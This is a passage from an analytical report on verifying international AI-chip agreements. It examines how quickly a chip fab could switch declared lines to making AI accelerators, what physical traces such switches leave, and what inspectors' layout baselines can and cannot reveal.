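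The new chip then needs a set of reticles. Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming* puts the number at around 30 for older processes and 70 to 80 for the most advanced ones, with some designs above 100. Nvidia says its H100 accelerator needs 89, according to Electronic Design.

The number of reticles in a set depends heavily on the scanners. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength of light, so they can print in one exposure some patterns that older machines must split across two or three reticles. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, says some sets exceeded 100 reticles before EUV arrived at around seven nanometres, and that the situation has since improved. A fab without EUV machines would have to consider triple or quadruple patterning at that scale.

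Estimates of the cost of a mask set vary, but all run to millions of dollars. In 2016 the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD put it at $2 million for 28 nanometres and $8–10 million for seven, according to Baas's university lecture slides, *Photomasks*. SemiAnalysis, in *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, estimates more than $10 million at seven nanometres and expects the cost to approach $40 million at three.

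Whether that is a lot depends on how many chips the mask set will print. Harry Levinson, a lithography specialist on the same panel as Fujimura, points out that there are only 19 B-2 bombers, so the price of a mask set for a chip used in nothing else would be significant even to an air force. A state that wanted accelerators in quantity could spread the price over many more chips. If it used a tenth of the Berkeley fab's capacity (5,000 wafers a month) and got 30 working accelerators from each wafer, it would make 150,000 chips a month. A $40 million set would then add about $270 to the cost of each chip in the first month and nothing after that until a reticle wore out.

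Making the plates, or reticles, also takes time. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019) found an average turnaround of 11 days per reticle for processes from seven to just under eleven nanometres. An earlier edition of the survey found nearly 12 days for similar processes, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017). These figures are only a rough guide to newer nodes, because fewer than 3,000 of the nearly 600,000 reticles in the 2019 survey were for EUV.

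Before a mask shop can write a reticle, computers must calculate the shapes to put on it, because light bends around such small features and the printed image never quite matches the reticle. Nvidia says this calculation could take up to half a month per reticle on ordinary processors and takes eight hours with its cuLitho software. TSMC has put cuLitho into production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's generative AI tool delivers a radical 60x performance boost for chipmakers*.

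Mask shops work on many reticles at once, so a set of 89 doesn't take 89 times 11 days. The fab can start wafers when the reticles for the lowest layers arrive, and it won't need those for the top layers for months. With enough mask-making capacity, a new set might delay the first wafers by only a few weeks.

Finally, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. They run test lots, measure the results, adjust recipes and sometimes send the design back for correction, which requires new reticles for the affected layers. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, an analyst note on a new Japanese chipmaker, says that reaching a commercial yield used to take three to six months after tape-out at mature nodes and now takes about a year at advanced ones. It attributes the increase to larger dies, denser transistors and more complicated wiring.

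A government might not wait for yields high enough to be profitable. Futurum puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000. If a wafer held 60 large dies and only a fifth of them worked, each good die would cost about $2,000 at the middle of that range. Phone makers couldn't afford that, but a state that badly wanted AI chips probably could.

### Months in the fab

Even when everything is ready, nothing comes out for a long time. Cycle time, the time from starting a wafer to finishing it, follows from a simple relation called Little's law:

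cycle time = lots in process / lots started per month

A fab that starts 4,000 lots a month and has 12,000 in process has a cycle time of three months. Semiconductor Engineering identifies waiting as the biggest contributor to cycle time. Queues grow as a fab runs closer to full capacity.

Fabs often measure their speed in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, a Berkeley engineering professor, puts the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best at 0.8. At the average rate, the H100's 89 reticles would take 89 to 134 days. This estimate is approximate because Leachman's figures predate the use of EUV lithography in mass production. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for two-nanometre chips, which is within that range.

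SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) calculates that fab cycle times have grown by 14.8 percent a year since 2020, which would about double them in five years. Rapidus, the Japanese company in van Gerven's article, promises shorter ones, with 50 days for ordinary lots and 15 for urgent ones, but these are targets because it doesn't plan mass production until 2027. Any fab can speed up a few lots by sending them to the front of every queue, but it can't do that for all of them because the queues would form again.

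Finished wafers still have to be cut up, packaged and tested. ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, says this can add four to eight weeks. Accelerators can take longer because they need special packages to hold their memory. SEMI reported in 2025 that a shortage of capacity for one such type of packaging, TSMC's CoWoS, was causing part-finished wafers to pile up.

In April 2024, Wei expected N2 production to start in the last quarter of 2025 and to bring in meaningful revenue only from the end of the first quarter of 2026 or the beginning of the second. He attributed the gap to cycle time and "back-end" work, meaning packaging and testing. His forecast suggests a combined delay of three to six months, depending on when in the last quarter of 2025 production started. A new node is slower at first than a mature one, so a line that has run for years might be faster.

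Operators can reconfigure a cascade far faster than a fab can switch products. When inspectors returned to Fordow after five days, the reconnected cascades were already producing enriched uranium. In that time, a fab that switched products would have patterned only a few layers. It would also have trouble undoing the change, because of the unfinished lots in the building. If a tenth of the Berkeley fab's wafers were accelerators, it would start 200 accelerator lots a month and, with a three-month cycle time, have about 600 in progress at any moment. An inspector who checked only the layout would not be able to identify these lots, because their boxes would look ordinary.

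### Prepared and unprepared switches

How long a switch takes depends mostly on what the operator did beforehand. In a prepared switch, the chip has already been through the line. Its design works, its recipes are tuned and its reticles are in storage. An unprepared switch starts without some or all of these.

| Stage | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Design for the node | Finished and proven | Often years, if starting from nothing |
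| Reticles | In storage, so hours to fetch | A few weeks before the first wafers can start |
| Route and recipes | Stored in the fab's software | Engineers write them and tune them on test lots |
| Yield | Known | About a year after tape-out to reach a commercial level |
| Pass through the fab | About 3 to 4.5 months | The same, for each test run and for production |
| Packaging and testing | 4 to 8 weeks | The same |
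| Until chips arrive in quantity | About 4 to 6 months | More than a year from a finished design |

The totals are estimates that combine figures from different sources and years. A reckless operator with a finished design could beat the last total and might have its first chips in five to seven months, if it ran full production without waiting for test results and accepted a poor yield. But a serious design fault would spoil every wafer in the fab, and the operator would lose months before discovering it.

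A state also would not have to do all the testing that commercial customers expect. Porsche Consulting says that qualification (proving that a chip is reliable and that the fab can make it consistently) can take up to half the time needed to introduce a new product, partly because stress tests can run for thousands of hours. A data centre operator who can replace failed chips could accept the risk of less testing.

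In a prepared switch, very little happens on the first day. A planner opens the next batch of lots under a different product code, and the reticles come out of storage when the first lots need them. Lots already in process carry on as phone processors, because their lower layers already hold the phone chip's transistors. (There is an exception. If two chips share their lower layers and differ only in the wiring above, the operator can decide between them late, and the switch takes weeks instead of months. A permitted accelerator and a faster, prohibited version could conceivably be related in this way.)

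Preparing in secret would be hard for a fab that had never made an accelerator, because it would have to run test lots, possibly for a year. Many of the fabs that matter would not need to, because they would have done this work legally before the agreement. If an agreement halted AI chip production at a fab that had been making accelerators and phone processors on the same node, the fab would be prepared to switch back to accelerators, with a proven design, engineers who know the recipes and the reticles on hand.

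Destroying the reticles would help less than their price suggests, because the design files, the tuned recipes and the experience behind them would remain. If the state had access to a mask shop that could make reticles for that node, it could order a new set for tens of millions of dollars and resume production a few weeks later than it could have with the originals.

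## Which switches leave a physical trace

According to premise 3, a fab's layout doesn't determine its product. This is true when an operator switches from phone processors to accelerators on the same node, but false when a memory chip plant switches to accelerators. In general, the more the new chip differs from the old one, the more machinery has to change.

The table lists four switches from least to most visible. The times run until the first production wafer enters the fab, so they don't include the months that wafers spend there. The times in the last three rows are rough estimates based mostly on TSMC's schedules, and a less experienced company would probably be slower.

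| Switch | Tools to change | Time to first wafer | What a visitor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another product on the same node | Usually none | Hours to a few weeks | The same tools in the same places |
| A neighbouring node | Perhaps 10 to 15 percent | Months to a year | Some tools leaving and others arriving |
| An old node to a leading one | Most or all | Several months to nearly two years, with the building ready | A clean room stripped and refilled |
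| Memory to logic | Many, especially for transistors and wiring | A year or more, and several years without a working process | Whole groups of tools shrinking or growing |

### Another product on the same node

In April 2024 most accelerators used five- or four-nanometre processes, TSMC confirmed, a generation behind the newest phones. Phone processors and accelerators have since converged on the same nodes. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), customers were using three-nanometre technology for phones, AI chips and cars, and the two-nanometre node had entered high-volume production with strong demand from both phone and AI customers.

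Accelerators may need extra wiring layers, which could change the mix of tools. In the theoretical Berkeley fab, with 60 patterned layers per wafer, each of the 50 scanners makes 60,000 passes a month. Suppose an accelerator needs four extra layers (fabs don't publish the difference). If a tenth of the wafers become accelerators, the fab has to make 20,000 more passes a month, a third of one scanner's work. If all of them do, the extra work would occupy more than three scanners.

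Even then, the operator could avoid buying more scanners by starting about 47,000 wafers a month instead of 50,000. Other tool groups, particularly those for wiring, might run short sooner, but starting fewer wafers would solve that too. A visitor would count the same number of machines before and after the switch.

One Chinese facility may have made this trade. In the Reuters report *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*, Potkin and Zhu (2024) cited three unnamed people who said Huawei used a single facility for both its Ascend AI chips and the Kirin chips in its phones. The sources said Huawei had prioritized the Ascend and slowed production of its Mate 60 phones as a result. Two of the three said low yield was holding back output. Huawei declined to comment, and the sources didn't disclose when the arrangement had begun.

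The account makes most sense if the two chips competed for at least some of the same tools, because otherwise Huawei's favouring one chip would not have reduced its supply of the other. But anonymous accounts are weak evidence, and a single "facility" could contain two separate lines.

Outsiders could see signs in the shops, where the Mate 60 was consistently out of stock and buyers complained of waiting a month. They couldn't tell from this what the fab was doing, because the phone was also selling well enough to help make Huawei China's top smartphone seller in the first two weeks of 2024. Huawei's driver-assistance computer, which contains Ascend chips, was running short too.

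TSMC's revenue shares overstate the evidence for the same thing on a much larger scale. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61 percent of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66 percent in the second, while smartphones fell from 26 percent to 22. But total revenue also grew. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), revenue from high-performance computing grew by 20 percent between the two quarters, while smartphone revenue shrank by only 4 percent. In dollars, smartphone revenue fell by about a tenth as much as high-performance computing revenue rose.

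The figures can't show whether any line changed from one product to the other, because they combine all of TSMC's fabs, the category includes chips other than accelerators, and phone sales vary with the season. Wei, the chief executive, came closer to describing such a change on the July 2026 call. He said that ordinary processors, graphics processors and custom AI chips all use the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that TSMC was working with its customers to divide the wafer supply among them.

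### How outsiders found the Sophgo dies

In the best-known case of AI dies reaching a forbidden user, the evidence came from a finished product, not a fab. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to analyse them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, which has several chips in one package. The firm found that TSMC had made one of the dies, although American export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

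In a Reuters report that October, Freifeld and Potkin cited two people familiar with the matter who said the die matched chips ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC had notified the United States government about two weeks earlier, after hearing of the finding, and had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Reuters could not determine how the chip got into Huawei's product. Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

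How much TSMC should have known is less clear. The company said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC confirmed that it told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of customer chip might have reached a restricted company. It added that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who uses the finished products, and for what.

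Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* largely accepts this defence. It argues that a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) can't tell from a design who developed it or what it is ultimately for, though this chip should probably have raised suspicion. But Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, told Reuters (2025) that the design was for AI applications and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China.

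Both could be right, because they are partly talking about different things. An engineer can learn a good deal from a die's pattern about what kind of chip it is, but almost nothing about who will end up with it. TSMC printed the dies from that pattern, so it had information about the kind of chip, whether or not anyone there examined the pattern with export rules in mind.

A foundry can also learn more about its customers' plans when it has a reason to. In July 2026 Wei told analysts that TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure its chips would not sit in inventory. Such checks are easier with a few giant cloud companies than with a small designer that may be hiding its real buyer.

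Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies to this design in recent years. Assuming 60 dies per wafer, that would be about 50,000 wafers. According to TSMC's annual report, its four largest manufacturing complexes had a combined capacity of more than 12.74 million wafers in 2024. The whole series would have used less than half of one percent of that, which would hardly change how a clean room looks.

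The American government responded with restrictions on customers and products. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of seven nanometres or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei. By April 2025 TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters, though the department had taken no public action against it.

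The breach concerned who received the chip, and nobody has shown that TSMC knowingly took part, so this was not the kind of secret switch an AI agreement would have to catch. A state that ran its own fab could also keep its accelerators in guarded data centres, so that no outside laboratory could buy one and open it.

### A neighbouring node

Moving to a neighbouring node changes the process and therefore some of the machines. In the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei of TSMC said that about 85 to 90 percent of the tools were common to the N7, N5, N3 and future N2 nodes. He said that converting capacity between them was "not free" but was much easier for TSMC because it clusters its fabs.

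He didn't explain whether the percentage counts machines, types of machine or their value. If it counts machines, an operator converting a line of 1,000 tools would have to add, replace or modify 100 to 150 of them. TSMC hasn't published a list, but EUV scanners are an obvious candidate. The original N7 process didn't use them, whereas N5 and N3 depend on them for many layers. An EUV scanner is roughly the size of a bus and takes months to install, so a visitor could hardly miss a new one. Other changes, such as a new processing chamber on an existing etching machine, could be much less conspicuous.

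TSMC has been converting N5 tools to N3 for at least two years. In April 2024 it expected the work to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 1 to 2 percentage points in the second half of that year. Quarterly revenue was about $20 billion and rising, so this amounted to at least $400 million to $800 million over the six months. That figure presumably includes output lost during the conversion as well as new equipment costs. It is large for one project but small compared with the $28 billion to $32 billion that TSMC planned to invest that year.

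Wei also explained on that call why TSMC could do it. The N3 and N5 fabs stand next to each other and are connected, he said, and not every node has that advantage. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* places much of both nodes' capacity at Fab 18 in Tainan, with four phases for N5 and four for N3. (A phase is a section of a site that TSMC builds and equips as a unit.)

When buildings are connected, the operator can either move a tool to the wafers or send the wafers to the tool. TSMC seems to do both. On its April and July 2026 calls, it listed "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3 separately from the conversion of N5 tools, but did not say what the support involves physically.

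The most plausible explanation is that one node's tools take over some of the steps for another node's wafers. An N7 line without enough EUV scanners can't make an N5 wafer from start to finish, but it can do many of the steps. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026), a newsletter summarising an interview with an unnamed expert, offers some support. It says N5 and N3 share some equipment for "backend" steps (probably the wiring layers), and that TSMC moved some orders to Fab 15B in central Taiwan as a result.

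If the support works that way, it leaves little physical trace. The machines stay where they are, and a visitor might at most notice more closed boxes moving between buildings. The arrangement can also change quickly. In April 2024 Wei said that TSMC had no firm plan to convert N7 capacity to N5, but by July 2025 N7 capacity was supporting N5 because TSMC was short of N5 capacity.

Tom's Hardware describes a central control system at TSMC's largest sites that gives different fabs standard recipes and tool configurations, which should make products easier to move between them. An operator could therefore move permitted chips to a second fab, keep their sales steady, and use the first fab's tools for something else.

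A full conversion is much easier to see. Global Semi Research reports that TSMC is clearing part of Fab 15B and installing N3 equipment there, aiming to produce another 25,000 wafers a month within a year. The newsletter is a weak source for the exact figures because it passes on one anonymous expert's account, but the method is fairly ordinary. TSMC keeps the clean room and staff and replaces some of the equipment. For much of that year, a visitor would see empty bays, crates, and technicians connecting new machines to gas, power and exhaust.

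The visitor couldn't learn from this which chip the new tools will make. N3 is used for phone chips as well as AI chips, so a conspicuous conversion may be entirely innocent. An operator who wants accelerators may also not need to convert, because N5 lines already make so many of them.

### An old node to a leading one

Very little equipment carries over when the oldest fabs are converted. In April 2026 TSMC said it planned to wind down Fab 2, which processes six-inch wafers, and Fab 5, which processes eight-inch ones, and use the space for leading-edge applications. It didn't mention reusing the tools, and most machines built for such small wafers can't handle 300-millimetre ones. TSMC also didn't specify whether it would use the space for making wafers or for other work, such as packaging.

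A somewhat newer plant, such as one making 28-nanometre chips on 300-millimetre wafers, could keep more of its equipment, perhaps including some cleaning tools, furnaces and ion implanters. It would still need EUV scanners, or many more passes through older scanners, along with new tools for depositing and etching far smaller structures. The building can also be an obstacle if its floor is too weak, its ceiling too low or its power supply too small.

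TSMC's schedules for new fabs give an idea of how long the equipment alone takes. Construction of its second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but TSMC didn't expect volume production until the second half of 2027. That leaves 15 to 20 months between a finished building and volume production, including the time wafers take to pass through the fab. The company is faster in Taiwan, where Global Semi Research expects tools to start arriving at a new N3 phase in Tainan early in 2027 and production to begin around the middle of the year, with another year to reach full output.

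Those timetables apply to a company that already has a working process. Wei said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production takes five to seven years. A state that tried to turn an old fab into a leading one would in effect be building a new fab inside the old building, and would have to keep the deliveries secret for months.

Analysts told Potkin and Zhu that Huawei may have got the advanced chip in its Mate 60 by adapting older lithography machines, with help from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. They described the method as more laborious and expensive than EUV, and probably less productive. So the absence of EUV scanners from a hall doesn't prove that its operator can't make AI chips, though it suggests that making them will be slow and costly.

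Even this switch leaves no trace if it happens before the tools arrive. TSMC said in April 2024 that its second fab in Japan would make chips from 40 nanometres down to six. Two years later it planned to make three-nanometre chips there instead, starting in 2028. A visitor to the site between the two announcements would have seen much the same unfinished building under either plan.

### Memory to logic

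Memory chips store data, while logic chips, such as phone processors and accelerators, do calculations. Factories for both use scanners, etchers, cleaning tools and closed boxes on overhead rails, but the proportions of tools differ because the chips have different structures.

DRAM, the main working memory in computers, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tall, very narrow capacitor, so its makers need a lot of equipment for etching deep holes and lining them with thin films. Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, has hundreds of layers stacked on the wafer, with holes etched through the whole stack. Leading logic chips have more complicated transistors and many more layers of wiring above them. To switch to logic, a memory maker would have to install tools for those transistors, add equipment for depositing and polishing metal, and remove or leave idle much of what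 it used for capacitors or stacks. A visitor who knew the previous layout would see that entire groups of tools had grown or shrunk.

The equipment might take a year or more, about as long as it does in a new logic fab. The process is a bigger obstacle, because a company that makes only memory has no logic node that an accelerator could be designed for, and would have to develop one or get it elsewhere. Companies that make both memory and logic, such as Samsung, have less to learn.

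Switching a fab from memory to logic is not always more visible than switching it from old to leading-edge chips. It comes last in the table because the operator usually needs both new tools and a new kind of process. But a recent DRAM fab already works with 300-millimetre wafers and may own EUV scanners, so it could keep more of its equipment than a fab built for six-inch wafers.

### Memory and packaging in other buildings

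A memory maker can contribute to AI chips without switching to logic. Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several DRAM dies stacked on a base die and joined by vertical connections. Memory companies make the DRAM dies in their own fabs. TSMC lists HBM base dies among the products that use N3, so some of them come from the same node as phone processors. An N3 line could therefore supply an essential part of an accelerator without printing any accelerators.

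CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) is TSMC's main method of packaging accelerators. It places the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, which carries data between them much faster than an ordinary circuit board could. CoWoS is a separate manufacturing process with its own tools and often its own buildings. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC runs eleven advanced packaging facilities in Taiwan, at Hsinchu, Tainan, Longtan, Taichung, Zhunan and Chiayi.

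The company that makes the dies may not package them. In April 2024 Wei said that TSMC was using outside packaging firms because it couldn't meet demand alone. He welcomed a plan by one of them, Amkor, to build a plant near TSMC's fabs in Arizona, and said that the customer always decides where packaging takes place. The dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B had also left TSMC before they became part of a Huawei processor.

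Packaging leaves a clearer trace than a change of product in the wafer fab. Phone processors generally use simpler packages, so a country that claimed to make only phone chips would have little reason to build a large CoWoS plant. CoWoS capacity has also been scarce, and in July 2026 Wei said that tight packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting its customers' growth. An operator that secretly printed many accelerator dies would need somewhere to package them, and existing plants might have no room.

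But a scarce process can expand quickly with enough funding. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow by 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027. One of the Tainan facilities is a former liquid-crystal display factory that is expected to handle more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, according to an industry report cited by Tom's Hardware. A converted display factory may not look like part of the AI industry from outside.

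The packaging trace has other gaps. Server processors and networking chips can also use advanced packages, so the equipment doesn't prove which chips are being packaged. A designer can avoid HBM by keeping more memory on the die or using ordinary DRAM, with some loss of performance or capacity. Fabrication and packaging can also happen far apart in time, because finished dies keep well in dry storage. A state could make dies on the declared line for a year, stockpile them, and wait to build the packaging plant until it was ready for inspectors to find out.

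## What a layout baseline can and cannot show in a fab

According to premise 5, a state can switch a declared line to making prohibited AI chips and a layout baseline will not reveal it. That is true only if the line's existing tools can make the prohibited chip. Other switches need new machines, which an accurate baseline would reveal.

Premise 4, that the baseline records layout and nothing else, depends on how closely inspectors describe each machine. Two etching tools of the same model can hold different processing chambers, so the entry "etcher, bay 4" would stay accurate even after a significant change of chambers. Inspectors could also list the chambers and options, but the baseline would still record only equipment.

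Reticles are harder to include. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2003), part of a planning roadmap the chip industry used to publish, counts a fab as "high-mix" if, among other things, it runs more than 50 products at once and each scanner prints fewer than 50 wafers, on average, between reticle changes. A scanner in the theoretical Berkeley fab makes about 2,000 passes a day, so at that rate it would change reticles at least 40 times a day. A list of which reticle was in which scanner would be out of date within an hour.

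There is no known published field test of a layout baseline in a working fab, so how well one performs in practice is unknown. The idea is also little developed in written proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that six would track chip production but only three include fab inspections.

### Five uses for the record

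Inspectors might use a layout baseline for five things, including catching a change of product. The table compares how well each use works in chip fabs and centrifuge plants.

| Function | Enrichment plant | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Set a ceiling on what the plant can make | The number of stages limits one pass, but the operator can re-feed | The tools limit how small the transistors can be, but weaker AI chips fit under that limit |
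| Estimate how much it can make | Count the centrifuges and allow for their type | Count the scanners and allow for their type and the number of layers |
| Confirm that there are no undeclared rooms, tools or exits | Compare the building with the plans | The same, though wafers are easy to carry out |
| Choose where to put monitors | Feed and withdrawal stations, key valves | Reticle stores, scanners, exits for finished wafers |
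| Warn of a change of product | New pipes or changed valves | New tools if the new chip needs them, otherwise nothing |

In both plants, operators can exceed the limit the layout implies by using the same equipment repeatedly, though this reduces output. An enrichment operator can re-feed the product to enrich it beyond what the piping achieves in one pass. A chipmaker can do something similar with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older kind, by splitting one fine pattern among several exposures. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes how SMIC used this method to get finer patterns from its immersion scanners, which are DUV machines that sharpen the image with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer.

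Re-feeding a cascade's output can in principle continue until the uranium is weapons-grade. Using extra exposures to make smaller transistors in an old fab is more limited, because the exposures add alignment errors and smaller transistors also need etching and deposition tools that the fab may not have.

Estimating output takes a short calculation, because lithography usually limits a fab's capacity:

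wafers per month = scanners × passes per scanner per month / passes per wafer

The Berkeley fab's scanners together make three million passes a month. An inspector who knew only that the products needed between 40 and 90 passes per wafer would estimate output at 33,000 to 75,000 wafers a month.

The scanner model matters as well. The 2003 roadmap expected a leading DUV scanner to process 5,000 wafers a week, about a third of the Berkeley rate. So does the product mix: ITRS put the capacity lost to frequent changeovers at 15 percent in a high-mix fab and 5 percent in a low-mix one. An operator who dropped most products to concentrate on one could therefore get about 12 percent more wafers from the same tools. (These are planning figures from two decades ago, not measurements.)

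If the whole Berkeley fab made accelerators, it could produce about 1.5 million a month. Governments would need a worst-case estimate like this to judge how quickly a state could stockpile accelerators after leaving an agreement. They could start with the commercial databases the OECD already uses, which list the location, volume, technical capabilities and planned expansions of individual fabs. Inspectors could check those entries by counting machines.

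A search for undeclared rooms, tools and exits works in a fab for the same reason as in an enrichment plant, because the inspector has a plan and looks for what isn't on it. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says that an automated overhead track, or "wafer bridge", connects two SMIC fabs. American export rules restrict one of them, while the other can import many advanced tools because it officially makes only older chips. A search should find the bridge, which would be as plain on a site plan as an extra pipe between two cascades, and inspectors would then know to treat the two buildings as one fab.

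Exits are harder to guard in a fab. One person can carry a box of 25 wafers, which would hold 750 accelerator dies at 30 working dies per wafer. A search of declared sites also can't find a secret fab. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the IAEA's early safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the states involved either abandoned their weapons programmes or had them exposed before building a weapon.

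The floor plan also helps inspectors place monitors. Every patterned layer must pass through a scanner, every reticle must come out of storage, and every finished wafer must leave through a door. With the plan, inspectors can monitor a few points that all production must pass and keep cameras away from the rest. Fabs will care about this because they want to keep their processes confidential. IEEE's *Factory Integration* (2023), a successor to the earlier roadmap, lists protecting recipes and tool settings from unauthorised viewing among the industry's security problems, even between a fab and its equipment suppliers. But a camera on a reticle store only records that a reticle went out. Inspectors would need a different kind of check to learn what is on it or to sample wafers.

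### Three declared lines

Suppose a state has declared three lines as making only permitted chips: a 28-nanometre line without EUV scanners, a seven-nanometre line that relies on DUV scanners, and a five-nanometre line making phone processors. Counting tools, searching for hidden rooms and placing monitors would work about equally well on all three, but the usefulness of the ceiling and the warning would depend on the line.

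**The 28-nanometre line.** A modern 28-nanometre line prints its finest layers with immersion scanners, the same family of machine that SMIC uses for much smaller features, so the scanners alone don't limit the line to 28 nanometres. The equipment that builds the transistors is a better guide to what the line can make. Transistors at 28 nanometres lie flat, while those on nodes from about 16 nanometres down stand up from the wafer as fins or, more recently, stacked sheets. Fins and sheets need different tools for etching, deposition and crystal growth. A line without these tools can't make anything like a leading accelerator, and inspectors who saw them arrive would have months of warning.

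SMIC's seven-nanometre line has everything it needs to make a capable AI chip. Patel and colleagues say its seven-nanometre-class process makes both the Kirin 9000S phone processor and the Ascend 910B accelerator, and that SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend's main die on this process and a slightly finer one. Their numbers are rough (they put the wafers Huawei obtained from TSMC through other companies in the thousands, far fewer than Heim's estimate implies), but the only claim that matters here is that both products came from one process. If so, a layout check on this line couldn't distinguish a month spent making phone processors from a month spent making accelerators. The ceiling would still exclude the densest new chips, at least in quantity.

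Most current accelerators come from the five-nanometre family of processes, so the ceiling on what a five-nanometre line can make does not rule them out. An inspector could establish how many accelerators the line might make but not whether it was making any. Even fabs, which hold the reticles, have struggled to detect customers who misstated how powerful a chip design was, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. An inspector with only a floor plan has far less information than a fab does.

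The verdict on each line also depends on where the agreement sets its boundary, and the table uses three possible rules. The first uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres (about 19 for Nvidia's H100). The second uses a TPP threshold of 4,800, which has been in American export rules since 2023.

| The agreement forbids | 28 nm line | 7 nm DUV line | 5 nm phone line |
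|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with the H100's performance density | Tools rule it out | Tools make it difficult | Tools allow it |
| Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Difficult on one die, possible with several in a package | Tools allow it | Tools allow it |
| Any chip built for AI | Tools allow it | Tools allow it | Tools allow it |

In the first row, the legal boundary roughly follows a boundary between tool sets, so a layout baseline is useful on the older lines. It is no use in the last row, because a chip built for AI is defined by its design, and every one of these lines can print that design in some form. In the middle row, density suits a layout check better than total performance does, because an operator can raise the total by putting more dies in a package, perhaps in another building, but needs better tools or a better design to raise the density.

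The ceiling rises as chip designs improve. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, used a seven-nanometre process and had about 54 billion transistors. The H100 followed in 2022 on a five-nanometre-class process, with about 80 billion on a die of similar size. It has about 50% more transistors than the A100 but performs more than three times as many 16-bit operations a second. Much of the gain came from rearranging the circuits and using more power. Engineers could apply some of the same ideas on an older production line without moving any machines.

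Companies choose their own node names, so they could evade a ban on named nodes by renaming a process. Negotiators might prefer such a ban, but a rule based on listed equipment would be harder to evade this way. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, escaped an 18-nanometre limit after regulators changed how they calculated the dimension. CXMT also began calling its process 19 nanometres instead of 17 or 18.5, without changing the process.

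### AI chips from older fabs

A ceiling is useful only if the chips below it are harmless, and engineers made useful AI chips long before five-nanometre fabs existed. Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), which entered its data centres in 2015, was made on a 28-nanometre process. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip made without EUV.

The table compares four older chips with Nvidia's B200, a widely used accelerator that is no longer the company's newest. The figures come from the makers' peak specifications, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

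| Chip | Process | TPP | Number to match one B200 | Power for that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v1 (2015) | 28 nm | 736 | 49 | 3.7 kW |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 2,000 | 18 | 5.4 kW |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 4,992 | 7 | 2.9 kW |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 15,824 | 2.3 | 1.6 kW |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 5 nm class | 36,000 | 1 | 1 kW |

The TPU's score makes it look better than it is, because Google built it to run trained neural networks using integer arithmetic, not to train new ones. The V100 is a fairer test of what an old process can do. One B200 contains two large dies, so eighteen V100s need about nine times as much silicon. They also use more than five times as much electricity.

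Whether that matters depends on how much computing power a violation takes. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A V100 can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At an average of 30 percent of that rate, it would complete about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations in 100 days, so reaching the limit in that time would take some 3,100 chips. With 60 dies on a wafer and half of them working, those chips would require about 100 wafers, or roughly four lots, which the Berkeley fab would print in a couple of hours.

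The chips would draw just under a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Under a limit this strict, a state could make up for its chips' inefficiency by using a modest number of them, and would have a fair chance of hiding them.

The same could hold at 28 nanometres. The first TPU could perform about 23 trillion operations a second on 16-bit whole numbers. If a new 28-nanometre training chip reached 20 trillion, the run would need about 19,000 chips, from perhaps 200 wafers if the dies were small. Nobody is known to sell such a chip, and connecting 19,000 of them efficiently would be a serious engineering project, but a government could attempt it.

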